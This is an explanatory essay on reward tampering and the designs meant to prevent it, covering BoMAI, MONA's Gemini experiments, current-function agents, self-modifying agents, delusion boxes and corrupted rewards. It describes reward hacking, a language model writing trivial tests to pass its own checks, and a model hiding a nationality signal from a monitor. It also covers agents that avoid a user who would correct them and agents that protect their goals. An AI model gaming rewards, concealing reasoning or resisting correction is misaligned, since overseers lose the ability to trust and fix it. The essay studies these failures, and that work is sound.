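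A ceiling on the score deters tampering more when honest work already scores close to it. If honest work scores 0.95 a step, tampering that takes 10 steps can't raise the agent's total score over 200 steps or fewer. But scores bunched near the top give the agent little guidance about which work was better.

With a single yes-or-no reward, the expected reward is the probability of a yes. An agent that gets a yes 95 times in 100 by working has a reason to tamper if tampering would raise that number to 99. An agent whose work always satisfies the scorer has no reason to forge a yes, but the camera might still break, or somebody might change the rule. The agent may then have a reason to keep people away from the scorer while leaving it intact.

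The motive to tamper disappears once nothing the agent does can raise its probability of reward any further, for example after it has received its only reward and nobody can take it back. Its horizon has then ended, and an agent with uncapped reward would also lose the motive at that point. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss several ways to avoid tampering, including quantilisation, which limits how hard an agent optimises its score, and myopia, which shortens the period over which it counts reward. They have concerns about all of them, though Cohen had earlier helped to design an agent that relies on myopia.

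### BoMAI: ending the episode at the door

That agent is BoMAI, the one in the sealed room. Its episode ends when the operator leaves, so a plan that needs the outside world gets it no reward, however likely the plan is to succeed.

BoMAI acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer fills in the rest of the episode with rewards of 0 before the door unlocks. A time limit ends any episode that runs too long. Cohen and colleagues sketch the building as a glass box inside layers of near-vacuum and concrete. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, a mechanism erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. They put the cost well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

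They prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. In some episodes the mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the agent's actions so that the agent can learn from the results. The mentor takes over more often when the agent expects to learn more, and the probability of this falls towards zero over time. The proof requires the agent to initially give some probability, however small, to the true model of its surroundings and the true description of how the mentor behaves.

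Proving that the agent is safe takes more work, because the agent also has to believe that events outside the room can't affect its reward. If it instead believed that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, it might trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that would later change that number.

Cohen and colleagues try to defeat such hypotheses with a penalty on memory. A model of the world that uses ℓ units of memory to calculate what happens during an episode gets an initial weight proportional to

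β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

At β = 1/2, a model that needs 20 extra units of memory starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens only has to keep track of the room, so it should need less memory than one that also follows events outside. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually plans only with models in which an episode's rewards don't depend on its effects outside the room.

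The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which the reward depends on outside events uses more memory than the true model. As preliminary evidence for the second assumption, Cohen and colleagues compared successful programs on ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning problems. Programs for larger tasks tended to use wider neural networks, from 20 units for a task with 2 variables to 1,600 for one with 24. This supports the general idea that modelling a bigger system takes more memory, but it is weak evidence that an accurate model of a room must grow to include the world outside.

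The guarantee applies only in the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Even then, BoMAI can mislead the operator and also has a reason to keep the operator in the room. If an operator who feels ill asks whether to see a doctor at once, the agent could lose the rest of its reward by truthfully saying yes. Cohen and colleagues reply that people can recover from such failures. Operators who discover that a proposal was faulty can return better informed and, in a new episode, ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal.

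The BoMAI paper takes blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it received a high reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This argument assumes that the operator leaves with sound judgement. An operator who leaves believing a harmful idea may spread it. BoMAI would have no incentive to cause this, but the proof doesn't rule it out as a side effect.

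### MONA: approval in place of future reward

BoMAI is too demanding to run, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies a related idea to systems that people can train. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Their target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps are both necessary for the high reward and neither is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it because training credits early actions with the rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

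ordinary training: reward now + expected future reward

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer can be a person or another program, and its approval is a prediction of how useful the action will be later. In the worked example, the first step of tampering earns 0 and an honest step earns 0.7. Under MONA, the agent would start tampering only if the overseer's approval of the tampering step exceeded its approval of the honest step by more than 0.7. It is enough for the overseer to see no particular use in the tampering step, even if it doesn't recognise the step as part of a plan to tamper.

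Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but none to influence later ones. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

Camera Dropbox is a small simulated world used to test the method against tampering. An agent on a grid, usually four squares by four, can push two boxes towards a hole in the corner. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. Pushing in one box honestly in 5 steps would score 0.95, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 20 steps would score 1.80.

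The researchers varied how many steps ahead the training method looked. The agent did not learn to block the camera with a horizon of one step, which is MONA, but it did with longer horizons. In a version of the world where blocking the view took up to three boxes, tampering first appeared at a longer horizon, as expected from the break-even calculation. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA stopped the behavior. This shows that MONA removes the reward for tampering and doesn't merely make the agent less likely to discover it.

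The approval in these experiments was unusually good because it came from a program that already solved the task in the intended way, which no overseer of a hard task would have. When random errors were added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, some horizon gave strong performance without tampering, but in practice designers won't know in advance which horizon that is.

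Two further experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In both, the model acted twice per episode. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second action also influenced the first action.

In the programming experiment, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for instance, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. It earned high rewards but did badly on tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA wrote better programs, although it earned lower rewards.

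In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A match earned 1 point and a mismatch earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

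After ordinary training, the model scored above that limit, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4 with or without that change.

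The monitor may not have taught the ordinarily trained model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the model still used the hidden signal. The researchers suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. The hidden signal came from the reward for the final decision.

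MONA stopped working when the approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model and used the outcome of that copy's decision as the approval. The trained model learned to slant its summaries so that the copy could infer the applicant's nationality. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks useful without seeing its result. This requirement resembles decoupled approval, another proposal for separating an agent's feedback from the effects of its actions.

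The researchers also report a fourth environment, a series of auctions, from which they learned little. They expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices, but the bidders kept competing under both methods.

### The price of a short horizon

A short horizon also keeps an agent from learning good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is faulty, a move the overseer doesn't understand may be brilliant or a way of cheating, and the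 overseer can't tell which.

How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval would produce the best possible behaviour. If the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do from each new position, the trained agent will do at least as well as that expert. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they consider better monitoring sufficient for those. They present it as preparation for much more capable systems.

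MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that looked up the expected answer to each test. Designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which gets harder as agents become able to do more in one step.

Training an agent with a short horizon also doesn't guarantee that it will have only short-term aims. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent may have acquired other aims elsewhere in its training and may cheat in pursuit of those. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests in a post about reward-seeking systems that outsiders might influence such a system by promising to reinforce its present actions much later, or to run many copies of it in simulations with different rewards. A system that cares only about reward in the current episode could still respond to the promise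 of simulations if it thought it might be one of the copies. Developers have fairly tight control over the rewards they give, but they can't stop distant actors from making competing offers.

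## Changing the rule that computes the score

A short planning horizon limits what an agent can gain by tampering with its scorer. Another repair works at any horizon, but only against *function tampering*, in which the agent changes the rule that turns information about the world into a score. This repair changes how the agent uses the rule, without making the rule harder to tamper with.

Suppose engineers have a program that uses an agent's observations to calculate how good the situation is. They put the program in a box that sends the result to a learning agent as reward. Unlike the sealed box, this one can be opened. The agent picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so once it understands that it could increase the reward by altering or replacing the box, it does so.

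The engineers could instead have the agent predict what would happen under each plan, run the same program on each prediction, and carry out the plan with the highest score. When the agent considers opening the box, it predicts a future with an altered box and a dirty floor. But it scores this prediction with the unaltered program, which gives a dirty floor a low score. The agent can open the box as easily as before, but it has nothing to gain from doing so.

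A clerk whose only instruction is to do whatever the note on the desk says can make the job easier by rewriting the note. Rewriting it gains the clerk nothing if they have already read the note and taken on the task written there, because their task stays the same.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that very capable ones would therefore often act against people's goals. Whether training produces agents with that goal is disputed. Dewey described an alternative, the *observation-utility maximiser*, which instead applies a utility function to its possible histories of actions and observations. He also described *value learners*, which must learn this function and can do so if their designers specify what counts as evidence about it.

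The second design solves what some researchers call the *easy problem of wireheading*. It is easy only in that the designers already have a program to put in the box. In the *hard problem*, they have no such program, for example because the agent is supposed to satisfy a person.

### Tracing the motive on a diagram

Everitt and colleagues make the argument precise with *causal influence diagrams*, which show what can affect what in a decision problem. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else. A solid arrow runs from a cause to something it can affect. A dotted arrow runs into a square from something the agent knows when it makes that decision.

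The diagrams help identify *instrumental goals*, the things an agent has reason to bring about because they lead to reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to influence an event only if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. The diagram must therefore show a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions through the event to a reward. If there is no such chain, the agent has no such goal. But a chain doesn't prove that the goal exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

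In the simplest case the agent takes an action A₁, which affects the next state of the world, S₂, and the reward R₂ depends on that state. Everitt and his co-authors add a set of parameters, written Θ (theta), that fix what the reward function pays for. Their value at step t is Θ_t, and the agent receives

R(S_t; Θ_t).

The reward that the designers intend is R(S_t; Θ\*), where Θ\* stands for the parameters that would encourage the task they have in mind. The actual parameters can differ from Θ\* at the start, and they can change at every step, because the users correct them or because the agent interferes. Two chains now run from the agent's action to its reward:

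A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

An agent can follow the upper chain and change the world, or follow the lower chain and change what the function rewards. The users care about the world and rarely about the parameters for their own sake, so they want the agent to earn its reward only through S₂, but an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no reason to prefer one chain to the other.

Everitt and colleagues count an influence on the parameters as tampering only when it breaks one of the conditions the designers rely on. The designers expect the function to match the intended one, at least eventually, if these conditions hold. Typically, the agent must leave the function's code alone and must not interfere with the feedback that updates it.

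### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a small world of square tiles containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it. At each step it receives a reward for whatever lies in the goal area at that moment:

reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the area).

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for Θ_diamond and −1 for Θ_rock. Each parameter has its own tile in the grid, and when the agent steps on that tile, the parameter switches between +1 and −1.

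Suppose there are 2 diamonds and 6 rocks, and the parameters start at their intended values. If the agent brings only the diamonds to the goal area, it gets a reward of 2 per step. If it steps on the rock tile, which makes rocks worth +1, and brings in everything, it gets 2 + 6 = 8 per step. The original reward function would give the same goal area 2 − 6 = −4 per step.

An ordinary agent at time k, with m steps in the episode, picks the plan with the highest expected value of

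R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m),

or, for short, the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). Each future state counts for what the function in force at that time will pay, so the agent compares 2 with 8 and steps on the tile. A *current-function agent* picks the plan with the highest expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k),

or the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). The only change is in the subscript of Θ. Every future state now counts for what the function would pay with its parameters at time k, when the agent is choosing. The agent compares 2 with −4 and leaves the tile alone.

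The current-function agent might well prefer a different Θ_k, since a function that also gave reward for rocks would make its task easier. But Θ_k is already set when the agent chooses an action, so no action can change it.

A longer planning horizon gives the ordinary agent more reason to tamper and the current-function agent less. Suppose that collecting only the diamonds takes 10 steps, while switching the sign and collecting everything takes 30, with the goal area empty until the work is done. Over 100 steps, collecting only the diamonds earns the ordinary agent 90 × 2 = 180, and tampering earns it 70 × 8 = 560. It tampers whenever it looks at least 37 steps ahead. For the current-function agent, tampering over 100 steps is worth 70 × (−4) = −280, and a longer horizon increases the loss. A better chance of switching the sign doesn't give this agent a reason to tamper either, because by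 its current function the rocks do harm whether or not the switch succeeds.

A penalty for tampering would not have the same effect on the ordinary agent. Designers could make the function deduct 1,000 points for stepping on a parameter tile. But as Everitt and colleagues observe, the original function can't penalize the agent once another has replaced it. If a single change removes the penalty along with the rest of the old rule, the agent never loses the points. They also mention that an ordinary agent has no motive to tamper with its function if the function already gives the maximum score in every state. Such a function would also give the agent no reason to work.

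In a blog post on the research, Everitt and colleagues describe an experiment in a similar grid where, as in the puzzle game Baba Is You, some rules are written in word blocks that the player can push. The grid had more rocks than diamonds, so the way to get the most reward was to push the reward word to the rocks and then collect those. An ordinary agent quickly learned to do this, while the current-function agent did not tamper. The ordinary agent collected more reward, but the current-function agent was much better at collecting diamonds, so a designer who looked only at reward would have picked the wrong agent.

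The experiment shows that the repair works in a case where the setup almost guaranteed that it would. The function had two possible settings, and the researchers had told the agent how the words on the grid determined which one applied.

Everitt and his co-authors trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described *Gödel machines*, programs that may rewrite any part of their own code, including the function that defines success. In his design, the machine evaluates simulated futures with its current function.

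### The price of the repair

A current-function agent may work towards one thing today and the opposite tomorrow. Suppose the function starts out wrong and gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agent has pushed four rocks into the goal area when a user corrects the parameters. The corrected function subtracts 4 points a step for those rocks, so the agent has to push them out again. Economists and computer scientists call this *time inconsistency*. The agent's plan at each step is sensible according to its current function, but when the function changes, the new plan undoes what the old one did.

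Designers can build a current-function agent to take this into account or to disregard it. An agent that foresees changes to its function predicts what it will really do later, under whatever function it will then have, and judges the results by the function it has now. On the diagram, a new chain appears:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R(S₃; Θ₁)

If the agent changes its future function, it also changes its future behaviour, which affects the states it cares about now. It does best by keeping the function as it is, so that it will keep pursuing what it wants today. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would generally protect their goals for this reason.

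In the full version of Everitt and colleagues' grid, the parameters start at the wrong values, and a user stands on one of the tiles. If the agent walks over that tile, the parameters change to their intended values. A wall beside the agent's starting position puts the tile on the direct route to the goal area, but the agent can walk around the tile, and an agent that foresees the correction does so. With 6 rocks and 2 diamonds, it expects 6 points a step from the rocks if the parameters stay uncorrected. If the user corrects them, it will bring diamonds to the goal area instead, and those are worth −2 under its present function.

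An agent that ignores changes to its reward function plans as if it will keep pursuing its present aims, whatever happens to the parameters. The method comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. This agent sets out to collect rocks and takes the direct route. It has no reason to avoid the user or to visit the parameter tiles, because it assumes that changing the parameters won't affect what it does later. Once it has passed the user, its function rewards diamonds, and it collects those.

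The table compares the results with 2 diamonds and 6 rocks. The ordinary agent switches whatever it needs to make both parameters +1.

| Agent | Final contents of goal area | Value by the starting function | Value by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 diamonds, 6 rocks | 4 | −4 |
| Current-function, foresees changes | 6 rocks | 6 | −6 |
| Current-function, ignores changes | 2 diamonds | −2 | 2 |

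By the designers' standard, the agent that protects its function does even worse here than the one that tampers for reward. It never changes the code, but it evades the person who could have fixed the code, which also breaks one of the designers' conditions. The agent is not *corrigible*, the term researchers use for an agent that lets people correct it.

The ignoring agent is corrigible because it is indifferent to changes in its future reward function, but this also makes it indifferent to damage to that function. If the parameters start at the right values and the rock tile lies in the agent's path, the agent has no reason to step around it. Once it steps on the tile, it will start bringing in rocks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent in their experiment would also start bringing in rocks if it accidentally pushed the reward word.

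The ignoring agent also doesn't prepare for being corrected. It can only push objects, so it can't get a diamond out of a corner. On its way to the rocks, it may push a diamond into a corner, because its current plan doesn't need diamonds, and then be unable to collect it after the correction. An agent that expected its aims to change could keep diamonds out of corners.

Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two variants to the designer, who has to decide whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting users change it. An agent that ignores changes may also be able to use a simpler algorithm, since it doesn't have to work out how a new function would alter its later decisions.

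A designer may make this choice without noticing. Everitt and his co-authors cite analyses of two standard learning methods, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA learns how good an action is from what the agent actually does next, so its estimates can include the effects of a changed function on later behaviour. Some variants may therefore take such changes into account. Q-learning uses the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it, and may therefore leave such changes out.

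### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The earlier paper *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compared three agents with far greater freedom to alter themselves. At every step, such an agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. In a second version, it directly chooses its next *policy*, the rule by which it picks actions. The model deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do, because a design that avoids harmful changes when it can make any change should also avoid them when it has fewer options.

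Their example is a chess program that enters its moves as text. Its utility is the reward it receives, which depends on whether its moves are legal and on who wins. Because of a bug in the text interface, the program can type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the function it will have at that moment, as the ordinary agent does in the grid. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent, switching to the constant function is always an optimal choice. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ. The switch therefore yields

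1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

which is the highest total possible. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 100, and a program that has to win games for its points can at best equal it. After typing the command, the program has no reason to prefer one chess move to another. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its constant score and resists anyone who would restore the old function. It may also turn out not to care whether people switch it off. The 2016 results do not settle which of these happens.

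An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current function but predicts its own behaviour as if it could not change itself. It values a plan the same whether or not the plan includes a self-modification, so it may choose either version. It doesn't set out to harm itself, but it may do so carelessly, like a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

A *realistic* agent judges outcomes by its current function and correctly predicts how it will behave later. It leaves the chess command alone because it foresees that a later version of itself, satisfied with any move, would lose games, which its current function rates as bad. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original function. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, so it may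 adopt a policy that would act badly in situations that never arise.

The designers don't have to forbid self-modification to get this result. A realistic agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, because the faster version behaves the same way. A penalty on all self-modification would block such improvements, and a rule that allowed only them would be hard to write. An earlier theorem by Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, and even ignorant agents have such a policy. The 2016 theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, so the result holds whichever one the agent picks.

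The ignorant and realistic agents correspond to the two current-function variants in the grid. In 2016 Everitt and his co-authors concluded that self-modification is harmless only if the agent both uses its current function and anticipates the consequences of changing it. But by 2021 Everitt and a different group saw a case for the agent that ignores such changes.

The papers disagree because they measure success differently. The 2016 paper uses the agent's initial utility function and assumes that it captures what the designers want, so any change to the agent's aims is a loss, and an agent that fails to guard against change is defective. The 2021 grid starts with a wrong function, so a change can be an improvement. In the table above, the agent that foresees changes ranks first by the starting function and last by the intended one. The more confident designers are that the starting function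 is right, the more valuable foresight is to them. They rarely have good reason to be confident, so the agent that accepts correction looks like the better default, provided that people keep watching for accidents.

Everitt and colleagues list resistance to correction among the problems of realistic agents, along with two others. If designers intend an agent to learn its goals by letting its utility function change with experience, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns. A realistic agent may also remove its own tendency to explore. It may need to try actions that look second-best to find out whether its beliefs about the world are wrong, but such exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

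### What the agent's construction must allow

The repair works only if the agent can apply the reward function to futures that have not happened, which Everitt and colleagues call *query access*. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent lacks it, since it receives rewards only for situations it has been in. The agent with the magic box also lacked it, because it could not check in advance what number the box would show if a sheet of paper covered the camera.

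The agent also needs a suitable model of the world. In pseudo-code by Everitt and colleagues, an ordinary agent predicts future rewards and adds them up. The agent that ignores changes predicts future states and scores each one with its current reward function. The agent that foresees changes must also predict the function's future parameters. It works out its last decision first, for every state and reward function it might have by then, and works backwards to the present one step at a time. This is feasible in a grid with two parameters, but adding states or parameters soon makes the number of combinations unmanageable.

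Many systems don't evaluate predicted futures in a separate step. Researchers call an agent *model-based* if it plans with predictions about the world, and *model-free* if it learns directly which actions tend to lead to reward. Everitt and colleagues believe that designers could convert most model-based methods fairly easily, while model-free ones may be harder. Their own experiment used a model-free agent, which learned separate forecasts for the number of rocks and the number of diamonds in the goal area, and followed the forecast for whichever object the current function rewarded. This works when the function depends on two countable things. Nobody has a short list of quantities that an agent could forecast separately for a function that judges whether an essay is good or an office is in order.

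The proofs about the two variants rest on further assumptions, which Everitt and colleagues say would be easy to miss without the diagrams. The reward function must be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read it, the agent may have reason to alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world and not its own future parameters. If it awarded points for having a generous reward function later, the agent would again have a reason to tamper with it.

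An agent that foresees changes to its function needs one more assumption, that the function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise it might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores changes has no such motive, because it plans as if it would never see its later functions. Everitt and his co-authors accept that many real settings will not fully meet these assumptions, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters.

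The agent only needs to be able to run the function on predicted futures, including futures in which some part of the computer has changed. It can do this even though the real world has no tile marked "reward parameter" and an actual agent would find the function and the rest of the world in the same computer. The diagrams separate the two, and the labels help people see why the motive to tamper disappears.

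The agent must also be able to compute what the function returns. Suppose its function is "whatever an ideal human society would decide after long deliberation". The agent can't simulate that society, so it has to estimate the verdict. If the imagined society would study a copy of the agent while deliberating, the copy could sway the decision, and the agent might then choose its actions partly to make the verdict easy to satisfy. The agent could therefore influence its function even though it was given the function directly. One possible remedy is for the agent to ignore any influence its choices have on the verdict and count only their effects on the real world, much like the agent that ignores changes to its function.

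The repair does not make the function correct or protect its inputs. The realistic chess program leaves its utility function alone, but Everitt and colleagues note that it may still alter the chessboard program to report high rewards for games the chess program has not won.

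## Feeding the scorer false inputs

A chess program commits *input tampering* when it makes the chessboard program report false wins. In the formula score = R(O(S)), it interferes with O and leaves R intact, so R gives a high score to a false observation.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this problem with an imaginary device that they called the *delusion box*. The box sits between the world and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and also writes a program d for the box to run:

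observation received = d(observation sent by the world).

At first, the program d leaves the agent's inputs unchanged. The agent can later replace d with a program that shows a clean floor whatever the camera records. The box represents any way an agent might control its own inputs, such as putting a photograph over a lens or hacking a sensor.

Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. All four are variants of AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, but they value different things.

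The *reward-seeking* agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum. This pays only if the box really exists. Suppose the agent gives that a probability P and expects an average reward of r without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even if a world without a box would pay full reward for honest work. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

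P > 1 / (2 − r).

At r = 0.7 the threshold is about 77 percent, and an agent that explores its surroundings can become surer than that.

The *goal-seeking* agent gets a single reward when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that reward. Suppose reaching the goal takes 10 steps, but 3 observations in a row are enough to show success. The box can supply those 3 observations right away, so the agent uses it once P exceeds 2^3 / 2^10, or about 0.8 percent.

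The *prediction-seeking* agent earns utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The world is hard to predict, so the agent has the box produce something simple, such as an endless row of zeros.

Only the *knowledge-seeking* agent has no lasting use for the box. It values observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may suit a general artificial intelligence best. But an agent that seeks only knowledge would choose between cleaning an office and flooding it by how much it expected to learn from each.

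Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments", because they don't have full proofs for all of them. They also consider a world that can alter the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then has little to lose except its code, and they argue that under reasonable conditions it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still watch for danger, because it only has to overwrite its reward and not the rest of its observation. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it sees, so it can't watch for danger without making prediction errors.

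### Why an untouched rule gives no protection

Ring and Orseau note that the design of a Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program from which the current-function agent descends, would not keep it from using the box. If a current-function agent's rule scores camera pictures, a predicted picture of a clean floor gets a perfect score, whether the camera is facing a clean floor or a photograph of one.

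Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of their world of rocks and diamonds. The agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. When it steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays in the same place in that view as the agent moves. The agent can get the most reward without changing the reward function, by filling all four tiles of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

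The fix for function tampering doesn't carry over directly to input tampering. The agent can run today's reward function on an imagined future, but it can't do the same with today's camera, which can only take pictures of the office as it actually is.

An agent may have less reason to tamper with the scorer's inputs if it needs the same inputs itself. For example, if the agent and the scorer share a camera, covering the lens also blocks a view the agent may need for its work. Giving the scorer a separate camera removes this deterrent.

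Designers could also base the reward on the full record of the agent's actions and observations, and withhold it from an agent that visited the tile with the fakes. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, since the function can reward only that behavior. In the diamond world, it would reward only an agent that takes one step up, walks to the right and stops. But designers who can write down the right actions in advance could program the agent to take them.

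### Valuing the world instead of the picture

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent's utility should depend on its model of the world and not directly on its observations. Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. A faked view of happy dogs would make his beliefs about them less accurate without helping them.

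Hibbard's agent learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the hidden states in that model. Because it can't be certain of those states, it takes an average. In simplified notation,

utility = sum over z of P(z | h) × u(z),

where h is the agent's history of actions and observations, z is one possible history of the hidden states, and u(z) is the value of that history.

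Hibbard's main example has three yes-or-no variables that follow a repeating pattern. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 point whenever it correctly names the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it set both of its observations to any values. At each step, the pattern has a 1 percent chance of slipping. An agent that keeps watching the real variables can correct for the slips, but one that fakes its observations gradually loses track, until its guesses are no better than a coin toss and earn 0.5 points on average. Hibbard proves that the agent in this example won't use the box.

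The proof depends on the slips, because in a fully predictable world an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, and its utility function would give it no reason to keep its observations accurate. Hibbard also acknowledges that he has shown his point only by examples, not for a broad class of agents.

A greater difficulty is that the designers have to define utility in terms of a model the agent hasn't learned yet. In Hibbard's approach, they supply a *specification*, such as a description, photographs or recordings, and an algorithm looks for the part of the learned model that fits it. The specification "the variable that the agent does not observe" fits exactly one variable in the toy world, but a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy" in the physical world requires the algorithm to find both John Smith and his health. Hibbard assumes that such algorithms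 exist. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps exploring.

The algorithm may also find the wrong part of the model. A detailed model of the office contains the floor, the camera and the camera's picture. If the designers specify cleanliness with photographs of clean floors, the photographs may match the picture in the model as well as they match the floor. An agent that values what the picture shows still has a motive to falsify it.

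In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that his agents need accurate models, but replies that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This doesn't answer the worry that the specification may pick out the wrong part of the model, which can happen even when the model is accurate in every detail.

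Everitt and colleagues later included Hibbard's idea in their causal framework. Their agent keeps a *belief state* B, a summary of what it has inferred about the world, and the reward function reads this summary:

reward = R(B; Θ),

with Θ standing for the function's parameters, as before. Observations still matter because they keep the beliefs accurate. An agent that has added a fake diamond to its view can know that no diamond is there, so the fake need not raise its reward. In their grid, trying to add a fifth fake clears the agent's view. To predict what it would then see, the agent has to keep track of the real diamonds.

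A belief state is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced it. One model might represent 90 percent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changes the model from one convention to the other and the reward function stays the same, the agent will start pursuing the opposite of its old aim. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its model from changing, even for the better. Designers can avoid that by having the agent ignore such changes when it plans, just as they can have it ignore changes to the reward function.

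Belief-based reward then solves input tampering as long as the reward function correctly determines from the belief state whether the task is complete. If it is wrong about some belief states, the agent can earn reward by getting into those. The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. Training a model only to predict camera images does not push it to represent dirt that no image will ever show, such as dirt behind a cabinet. Designers can partly correct for this by rewarding the robot only when the evidence is clear, so that it has a reason to move the cabinet and look.

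### Learning from rewards that may be false

Designers who can't prevent false rewards may hope that the agent will learn to recognise them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when this is possible. In their model, each state s has a *true reward* Ṙ(s), which reflects what the designers want, and an *observed reward* R̂(s), which the agent receives. A corruption function C connects the two:

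R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" models false inputs with a function C, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. C may leave the reward unchanged in most states. But in one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. The paper judges an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in.

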